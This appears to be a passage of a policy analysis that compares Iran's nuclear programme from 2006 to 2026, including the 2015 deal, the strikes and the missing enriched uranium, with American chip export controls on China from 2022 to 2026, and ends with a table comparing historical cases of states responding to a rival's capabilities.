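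The United Nations Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, after Iran refused to stop enriching uranium. American and European sanctions from 2010 to 2012 did far more damage because they targeted Iran's central bank and its oil. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. In 2015 the American treasury secretary, Jack Lew, said that Iran's economy was 15 to 20 percent smaller than it would have been on its earlier growth path.

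Iran kept building centrifuges anyway. It had 164 running in the spring of 2006 and about 19,000 installed by late 2013, of which some 10,000 were enriching uranium. Its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, often said that sanctions had produced the centrifuges.

The sanctions did give Iran a reason to bargain. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted. But the talks also depended on an American concession. In 2005 Iran had offered the Europeans a plan that would have started with about 3,000 centrifuges, and they turned it down, partly because the Bush administration would not accept any centrifuges. Obama's negotiators let Iran keep some enrichment. After eight years of pressure, Iran agreed to a higher limit than it had proposed in 2005, although with much stricter inspections.

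### The agreement of 2015

Iran signed up to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Vienna on 14 July 2015, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. These were its main limits:

| | Before | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 6,104 installed, 5,060 of them enriching | 10 years |
| Enrichment | Up to 20 percent | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
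| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg of uranium gas, or about 200 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | About 2,700 centrifuges | No enrichment | 15 years |

Iran also removed the core of a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium. Inspectors could watch Iran's centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mines and mills for 25, so a secret plant would have needed a secret supply of machines and ore. In return, the other parties lifted the nuclear sanctions.

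The American government estimated that the deal raised Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. A rough calculation gives similar figures. Ten thousand IR-1s do about 9,000 units of work a year, so with plenty of low-enriched uranium they could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in two months. The 5,060 machines that Iran could run under the deal do about 4,550 units a year. If Iran used up its 200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and then continued with natural uranium, it would need about 4,400 units, or nearly twelve months.

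Baruch had worried in 1946 that a single veto could protect a country that cheated. The 2015 Iran deal addressed this. If any of the major powers in the deal complained that Iran had broken it, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so a veto could not block their return.

The deal's critics objected that it did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported abroad, and that its main limits would expire. Iran could then legally build as many centrifuges as it liked, with a stronger economy. The deal postponed this commitment problem without solving it. The negotiators could hope that relations would be better in ten or fifteen years, but nobody could promise that.

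### Withdrawal and 60 percent

On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran complied for another year, hoping that the Europeans would make up for the lost trade, and began to exceed the limits in the summer of 2019.

Sabotage then prompted Iran to escalate. In November 2020 a remotely controlled gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the warhead programme before 2003. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent and restricting inspections. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and, less than a week later, began enriching to 60 percent, a level no other country without nuclear weapons was producing.

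President Joe Biden tried to revive the deal. In the talks Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would abandon it again, which Biden had no power to give.

By 2025 the time Iran needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb had almost stopped being a useful measure. A single group of 174 IR-6s, newer Iranian centrifuges that each perform about five separative work units a year, could make that much from 60 percent enriched uranium in less than a month, and Iran had thousands of advanced centrifuges. It would still have needed months to turn the material into a working weapon, or longer to make one small enough to fit on a missile.

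### Why the threshold did not protect Iran

Iran was now a threshold state, and its leaders hoped for some of the protection of a bomb without having built one, since an attacker would have to consider that Iran might respond by building it. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues that this kind of threat can deter an attack if three conditions hold: the state can make bomb material, the stakes are high for it, and its programme is not clearly meant for weapons. Brewer finds that Iran met all three conditions between 2023 and 2025 and that Israel attacked it anyway.

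At first the hedge seemed to work. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Iran-backed militias attacked American forces more than 170 times in four months. The United States was slow to hit back, and it twice persuaded its European allies not to censure Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared that Iran would expand its nuclear work. In January 2024 the head of Iran's nuclear organisation said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence.

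In April 2024 Israel killed seven Iranian officers at a consulate in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. The Revolutionary Guard officer responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that Iran would rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked them. Israel responded by destroying air-defence equipment that guarded one of the sites. Over the next six months it crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and then wrecked much of Iran's remaining air defence and missile-fuel production.

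Iranian officials made fewer nuclear threats that autumn than in the spring, although an attack had become more likely. Brewer takes this as a sign that they had come to see the threats as dangerous to Iran. Meanwhile Iranian scientists were quietly doing computer modelling, explosives work and metallurgy that would shorten the last steps to a bomb, and American and Israeli intelligence noticed. By July 2024 American agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.

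Brewer gives several reasons for the failure. Iran had lost its other means of retaliation, so Israel had less to fear. Israeli leaders probably trusted their intelligence services to detect a dash for a bomb in time to stop it. And Iran could easily threaten to build a bomb but could not convince anyone that it would hold back if left alone. The political scientist Tristan Volpe had predicted this difficulty for states so close to a weapon.

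Israel considered bombing Iran's nuclear sites in October 2024 and didn't, which seems to count against Brewer's argument. He attributes the restraint to American pressure, and Israel did attack once a president who raised fewer objections was in office. But the Biden administration worried, among other things, that Iran might respond to an attack by building a bomb. Iran's closeness to a bomb may therefore have deterred Israel for a few months through its effect on American policy.

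### June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement for the first time in almost twenty years. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again.

Israel called the attack pre-emptive. By the usual definitions it was preventive, because American and Israeli intelligence both believed that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a bomb. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could have had one in a year, or perhaps within a few months.

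Israeli aircraft hit nuclear sites, missile bases and air defences, and killed several of Iran's top commanders and more than a dozen scientists, including Abbasi. On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. After giving warning, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. Iranian missiles had killed about 30 people in Israel, and Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead in Iran.

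Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. Within days, reporters obtained an early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The CIA's director said rebuilding would take years, and the Pentagon later estimated the delay at one to two years.

The dispute was partly about what to measure. Iran had lost the ability to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) describes satellite images of wrecked plants for turning uranium into gas and metal, and damage to all three main enrichment sites and a centrifuge factory. Rebuilding these would take years. But Iran could try for a single bomb with much less, because its 60 percent uranium lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs. If it had kept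 a few hundred centrifuges elsewhere, it could enrich that uranium to weapons grade in weeks. It would then need a new place to turn the uranium into metal, because the raids had destroyed the known one.

### The missing uranium

The last full count of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) puts the stock on that date at 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. The 60 percent material contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms for one bomb, so Iran had enough for ten if it enriched the material further.

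Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, as PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* explains, but none have seen it since the attacks began and the agency stopped its checks. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Britain, France and Germany had already started the process that restored UN sanctions that month. In November the IAEA's board demanded an account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day, as Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

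Iran let inspectors visit sites that had escaped the bombing but kept them out of the others, arguing that normal inspections were impossible while its enemies were threatening to attack again. For those, the agency had to rely on commercial satellite photographs. Early in February 2026 it told Iran that the photographs showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where some of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was stored.

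By June 2026 the agency could not report the size, location or chemical form of the stock, or the condition of the centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026). In September its board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia, which can veto any action there, voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 13 November, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency also didn't know the exact location of the Isfahan plant it had planned to inspect on 13 June 2025, or whether the plant contained uranium.

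### The war of 2026

In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters. Trump sent a large force to the region while American and Iranian envoys held talks on the nuclear programme. The envoys met on 17 and 26 February, and experts were due to continue the talks in Vienna the following week, but on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

Trump named several aims, including bringing down the Iranian government and ensuring that Iran could never get a nuclear bomb. He had told Congress that month that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme, which he had earlier called obliterated. The opening strikes killed Khamenei and many other senior officials while they were meeting. The government survived, and clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him.

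Iran had fought cautiously in June 2025, but now it fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases across the Gulf and at the countries that hosted them, hitting oil and gas plants, airports and commercial data centres. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed, causing the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. Brewer argues that Iran had held back in earlier rounds because its leaders thought their enemies' aims were limited, and that a government fighting for its survival has no such reason for restraint.

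A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed within days and the American navy blockaded Iran's ports. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and reopen the strait. Under the memorandum, Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive its sanctions but not permanently end them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The two governments gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the rest.

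Iran and the United States were soon arguing about the order of the steps. On 24 June the head of the IAEA said that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, and Iran replied that this could happen only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Iran was keeping its uranium and the United States its sanctions because these were their main means of keeping the other side in negotiations. On 8 July, after Iran attacked three merchant ships in the strait, Trump declared the memorandum dead. American aircraft struck 80 targets, and the blockade and sanctions returned.

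The two sides have traded smaller attacks since then. In mid-November, traffic through the strait was still about 65 percent below its prewar level. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that the uranium will not leave the country, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports. Trump has said he doesn't need a deal to end the war, according to CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site*.

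The war has killed thousands of people. On its first day an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon had acknowledged 23 American military deaths by late October, and in November it put the war's cost so far at $48.3 billion. That excludes repairs to American bases, which officials expect to cost at least another $5 billion. American forces used about 65 percent of their Patriot interceptors between February and July. In November voters angry about prices and the war helped give the Democrats control of both houses of Congress.

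### Time bought, or a programme out of sight?

Supporters of the strikes can point out that Iran has no bomb and that nobody has shown it to be enriching uranium. Iran has also lost its big plants and many of its experienced scientists. Israel and the United States can attack again, as they did in 2026. On this view, no single strike has to end the programme, so long as they can keep destroying whatever Iran rebuilds.

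But the second attack had much worse consequences than the first. The war of June 2025 lasted 12 days and ended with a salvo that Iran had announced in advance. Eight months later the same governments attacked again, and the fighting and the blockade were still going on in December. An attacker also needs to know where its targets are. Before June 2025 inspectors could say how much 60 percent enriched uranium Iran had, to the nearest 100 grams, and now they cannot say where it is. Israeli and American intelligence may know more than the IAEA. They followed the secret work of 2024 closely, and they must have had good sources to kill so many commanders in one morning. But no outsider can check their information, and American intelligence was wrong about Iraq after four years without inspectors there.

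The effect on Iran's motives is harder to judge. In January 2025 American agencies reported growing pressure on Khamenei to restart the weapons programme he had halted in 2003. The attackers then killed him. Iran has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it says the June memorandum included a promise not to build a bomb. But it now has a stronger reason to want one, and less reason to trust an offer, because both attacks came during talks. The Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* explains that Iran demands a guarantee against further strikes and proof that sanctions have been lifted before it reduces its stock. Iraq took about six years after the Osirak raid to begin building on a large scale, so a year and a half of apparent restraint is weak evidence of Iran's intentions.

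For more than three years, the 2015 agreement kept Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, and inspectors could confirm this. It was the least expensive of the efforts to delay Iran. But its limit on centrifuges would have started to expire at about the time the 2026 war began, so even if the deal had survived, it would have needed a successor. The limits on the uranium stockpile and on enrichment would have lasted until about 2031.

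### What other governments may conclude

Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, argued in July 2025 that only diplomacy could prevent an Iranian bomb. Other governments are more likely to study what went wrong for Iran. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls Iran a "hard hedger", a state that puts many of the pieces of a weapon in place and stops there. His book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) describes three other routes: sprinting openly for a weapon, building one in secret, or building one while a great power protects the state.

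Iran's experience suggests that hedging in plain view is a worse strategy than sprinting for a bomb, building one in secret or relying on a powerful state's protection, at least for a state whose enemies can bomb it. Few states are strong enough to sprint. Secrecy also has a poor record. Narang counts only South Africa as having built a bomb that way, and Israel's penetration of Iran suggests that hiding has become harder. Protection has worked better. Narang argues that Israel and Pakistan got their weapons because the United States put other interests ahead of stopping them, and that China did much the same for North Korea.

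Some governments may seek a protector instead of building a bomb. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025, but this was a week after Israel bombed Qatar, an American ally, so the pact may owe more to doubts about Washington than to the fate of Iran's programme. Brewer expects some of the next hedgers to be American allies. The United States would have more ways to press them, as it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, but would find it much harder to threaten to bomb them.

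## American chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

Israel and the United States could bomb Iran partly because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China has hundreds, so American governments have instead tried to slow its progress in AI by restricting sales to China of the best chips and the machines that make them since October 2022. Three weeks before the first rules came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

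### Why chips

To build a leading AI model, a company needs good researchers, data, algorithms and a great deal of compute. Customs officers cannot stop algorithms from spreading through published papers and engineers who change jobs. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and developers need tens of thousands of them at a time.

Very few companies can supply the chips used to train large AI models. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A few American and Japanese firms make most of the other essential chipmaking equipment.

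American law applies to many of these foreign companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American machines or software can need an American export licence, as if it had been shipped from California.

The United States tried something similar in the 1940s, when it bought up the world's rich uranium deposits, but the Soviet Union found ore elsewhere. China's task takes much longer, because its companies have to learn to make advanced chips and eventually the machines that produce them.

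### Four years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issues the rules. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises the first set, issued in October 2022. These rules aimed to restrict China's access to advanced chips, its supercomputers and its ability to make advanced chips. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections but almost the same processing power. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s to train the models that startled American investors in January 2025.

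BIS closed that gap a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new test ignored connection speed and relied mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's later H200 chip does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit was 4,800, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400.

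In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the purpose as delaying Chinese AI and impairing the growth of a Chinese chip industry, a much broader aim than keeping particular chips from the Chinese army.

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued its most ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with few limits for close allies and caps for most other countries. It also covered the weights of some of the most capable closed models. In *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), the chip industry's trade body complained that the government had written the rule without formally consulting companies. In May 2025 the Trump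 administration said it would not enforce the rule.

President Trump has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 his government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, and in July it said they could resume. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, that autumn, Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence for chips of that class. Exporters had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their chips, and shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of those to American customers. The chips also had to pass through the United States for testing, which let the government collect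 a 25 percent tariff on them.

BIS tightened the rules again in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), because Chinese companies had been using data centres in other countries to rent chips that they could not legally buy. The new requirement applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than a developer would want to train a leading model. BIS's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. American official documents now use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the phrase in this rule does not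 mean AI that surpasses people.

In December 2026 the rules stand as follows:

| What a Chinese company might want | American position |
|---|---|
| Chips stronger than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series | Officials presume refusal |
| The H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker controlled chips | Officials decide case by case, under the conditions of January 2026 |
| Large amounts of compute rented abroad | The data centre's chips need a licence; existing suppliers have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Online shops' and social media companies' recommendation systems are exempt |
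| Chips sent through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Exporters need a licence, with an exemption for American-owned buyers |
| The most advanced chipmaking machines | The United States and its allies withhold them, but ASML can still sell some older models |
| Weights of American models | No specific licence rule, since BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November |

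### CoCom

The United States and its allies ran a similar embargo during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994 they limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom had no treaty. Its members, 17 by the end, agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses, and each government policed its own companies.

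The Soviet Union obtained some embargoed technology despite CoCom's controls. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold it machine tools and controllers for making quieter submarine propellers. KGB papers that a Soviet officer passed to France in 1981 described a large organised effort to buy or steal embargoed technology. Soviet computing still fell behind. It's hard to say how much CoCom contributed to this, because Soviet industry also struggled with technology that nobody withheld.

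China has more ways to retaliate than the Soviet bloc, which traded fairly little with the West. It is a major customer of the companies that the chip controls restrict, and it supplies minerals those companies need. The allies are also less united. CoCom worked by unanimous agreement, whereas the United States announced the October 2022 rules alone and then spent months persuading the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of their own chipmaking equipment, which they did in 2023.

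### What China makes, buys and smuggles

Estimates of China's AI computing power are rough. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI compiled public records of large AI computing clusters and found that the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent. The records covered only a minority of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies had reasons not to disclose theirs.

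China's leading AI chips come from Huawei, which American rules cut off from TSMC in 2020. In August 2023 Huawei surprised Washington with a phone whose processor was made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC on older ASML machines. SMIC did this by exposing each layer of the chip several times, which takes longer and produces more faulty chips. An American export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated later in 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's output was about 5 percent of Nvidia's, and that this share would fall to about 2 percent by 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster.

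The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei, which ordered them through intermediaries that hid its identity.

Smuggling is harder to count. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could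 stop smuggling alone. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia.

Many of the senators' questions were about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that investigators suspect of passing chips to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, uses *New York Times* reporting to explain how Megaspeed got its chips. In October 2023 the United States barred sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they operated. Three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly formed Singaporean firm, and four days after that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, then won Alibaba as its main customer, borrowed billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. The purchases needed no licence because the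 company was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies went on supplying it with Nvidia chips. Huang could not or would not tell the senators how many it received.

Legal chip sales to China may matter more than smuggling. The Commerce Department approved licences for 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to send there, according to congressional records summarised in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That is about six times CNAS's middle estimate for a full year of smuggling, and the approvals took only six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some buyers were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though a few were added only after their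 licences were approved.

Far fewer of these chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres, mainly because Beijing restricted imports through its own licences for the H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese government admitted only a limited number in August, when Chinese chips already led the domestic market. Reuters reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because mainland authorities would not let them in. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of such chips to China in the three months to late October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

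### What a gap of months can mean

China's best models are close behind America's. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, used scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to calculate in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The gap doesn't show whether the controls work, mainly because nobody knows how large it would be without them. Even so, some people cite its small size as proof that the controls have failed, and others cite its persistence as proof that they work.

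Suppose the compute behind the best models, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. A country that can put only a fifth as much into its best model will reach each level log 5 ÷ log 10 = 0.7 years later, or a little over eight months. But Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised about $53 billion over three years for AI and cloud computing, while Amazon planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025. If Chinese developers would have had a third as much compute even without controls, they would have been nearly six months behind anyway. The controls would then account for less than three months of the eight-month gap.

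Chinese developers can also narrow the measured gap without easing their compute shortage. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger American one. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes unauthorised distillation campaigns as a way around the chip controls. A follower can also concentrate its scarce chips on a single flagship model and look nearly level, but it could still run far fewer copies than the leader. That matters more as companies put large teams of AI agents to work on research.

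Raschka also compared open models with closed ones. He found that the best open American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, further than Kimi, even though Amazon can buy any chip it likes. Leading American companies also have stronger models than those they release, so comparing public models probably understates their lead.

### Minerals and truces

China first responded by restricting exports of materials. In the summer of 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some chips and military electronics. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

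Rare earths gave China much more leverage. These metals go into the magnets of electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks some car factories in the United States and Europe had to stop production. The United States and China made a truce in May and repaired it in June, and in July the United States dropped restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed weeks earlier.

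The same thing happened on a larger scale in autumn 2025. On 29 September the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced that it would require permission to export even foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, using much the same legal device as the American foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff. He and Xi met on 30 October, and both sides backed down. BIS suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026, with an option to extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). China suspended its October controls for a year but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

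China has also tried to rely less on American chips. It created a third state investment fund for the chip industry in 2024, worth about $47 billion, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. China's limits on H200 imports fit the same policy.

### The case for the controls

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. After a classified briefing in April 2026, the chairmen of two House committees said the controls had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Outsiders can't check what they heard, and both men already favoured tighter rules.

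The equipment controls seem more likely to have a lasting effect than the chip controls. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS argue that withholding chips limits what China can get today, while withholding chipmaking machines limits what it can make for years. Huawei's low output supports their argument. If AI is starting to speed up AI research, a lead in compute could matter more each year, because the country with more chips could run more automated researchers.

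Supporters also see the controls as a bargaining tool. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese negotiators wanted the limits on high-bandwidth memory eased as part of a trade deal, so Beijing evidently valued the restricted memory. Supporters see smuggling as a reason to enforce the rules better. Megaspeed got its chips through gaps in the rules as much as by breaking them, and the November rule closes some of those gaps. The controls have also cost far less than the Iran war, and Washington can reverse them quickly.

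### The case against

Huang, whose company Nvidia loses sales to the controls, has made the best-known argument against them. He wants the world to build its AI on American technology, and in May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Chinese companies that once ignored Huawei's chips had to buy them, and their orders paid for better ones. China was already trying to build its own chip industry before the controls, and set up its first large state fund for it in 2014. But Chinese internet companies had little reason to help until 2022.

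Using this leverage also weakens it. Threats work best on states that depend on the country making them, as Miller found for nuclear programmes, and every Chinese chip that replaces an American one makes China less dependent. China has meanwhile learned how much the United States depends on Chinese rare earths. By 2025 American negotiators were giving up chip restrictions to get rare-earth magnets.

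The most serious objection is that Chinese leaders can reasonably conclude the United States aims to hold their country down for good, since American officials say they want the largest possible lead and have set out to impair China's own chip industry. This worsens the commitment problem. If the United States did gain a decisive lead, Beijing would have little reason to believe a promise not to exploit it. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS want Trump to talk to Xi about military AI, but the measures they propose are meant to prevent accidents and improve stability, and would not make such a promise believable.

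Beijing's refusal of the H200 weakens Huang's argument, which works only if China is willing to stay dependent on American chips. It is also some evidence for the critics' claim that the controls pushed China towards independence, because Chinese companies still want the chips and their government is stopping them. The supporters' case is stronger for chipmaking machines than for chips, because China can do without the H200 more easily than it can replace ASML's machines.

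Since 2022 the United States has made its controls less effective by giving China strong reasons to build its own industry and then licensing nearly 900,000 of the chips it was trying to deny. Congress may soon limit that kind of reversal. McGuire expects it to pass two bills by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would ban sales of ASML's remaining immersion machines, the best that China can still buy. The AI Overwatch Act would make American policy more predictable, but it would also take away something a president could offer Beijing the next time rare earths run short.

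## What the eight cases have in common, and where they differ

The eight cases contain fourteen contests, because some incumbents faced several rivals and China faced two incumbents over its bomb. The middle columns give the answers to the four questions from the worked example.

| Rival capability | Response | How sure and near? | Could it be found and destroyed? | What could the rival do? | Could a promise be checked and kept? | About ten years later |
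|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German fleet, 1904 | Britain outbuilt it | Likely, years off | Yes, in harbour | War | Ships easy to count; no deal | Britain led by 45 big ships to 26 |
| American fleet, 1916 | Britain signed a treaty | Almost certain | Not considered | Build faster | Yes, until 1936 | Equal limits in force |
| Soviet bomb, 1945 | US offered international control, then raced | Sure, thought years off | Few known targets | Overrun western Europe | No, Stalin refused inspectors | 150 Soviet warheads |
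| Chinese bomb, 1964 | US studied attacks, then accepted it | Sure and near | Partly | Hit Taiwan or US bases | Doubtful | Small arsenal, warmer relations |
| Chinese arsenal, 1969 | Soviet Union threatened it | Already built | Partly | Long war, perhaps nuclear | On the border only | Arsenal kept, China closer to US |
| US missile defence, 1983 | Soviet Union bargained and planned countermeasures | Decades off, might fail | Satellites only | Thousands of warheads | Partly | No shield, START signed |
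| Iraqi reactor, 1981 | Israel bombed it | Disputed | Yes, one reactor | Little | Inspectors present, Israel distrustful | Larger secret programme, no bomb |
| Suspected Iraqi weapons, 2003 | US invaded | Wrongly thought likely | Nothing to find | Little | Inspectors present, US distrustful | No weapons, over 100,000 civilians dead |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Israel bombed it quietly | Almost finished | Yes, one building | Little | No, Syria hid it | No sign of another |
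| South Korea and Taiwan, 1975–76 | US threatened loans, reactors and protection | Years off | Not considered | Little | Only under close watch | South Korea had stopped; Taiwan stopped in 1988 |
| North Korea, 1994 | US planned a strike, then made a deal | Near | Reactor yes, hidden plutonium no | Shell Seoul | Freeze yes, the rest no | Deal dead, material for several bombs |
| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions, then a deal | Far off | Yes, once Libya opened its sites | Little | Yes | Programme gone, Gaddafi killed |
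| Iran, 2002–26 | Sabotage, sanctions, a deal, bombing | Weeks from bomb material by 2025 | Plants yes, uranium no | Missiles, closing Hormuz | Yes, until the US left | No bomb, uranium missing, war |
| Chinese AI, 2022 | US withheld chips | Disputed | Chips can be withheld | Withhold rare earths | No deal on offer | After four years, a gap of months |

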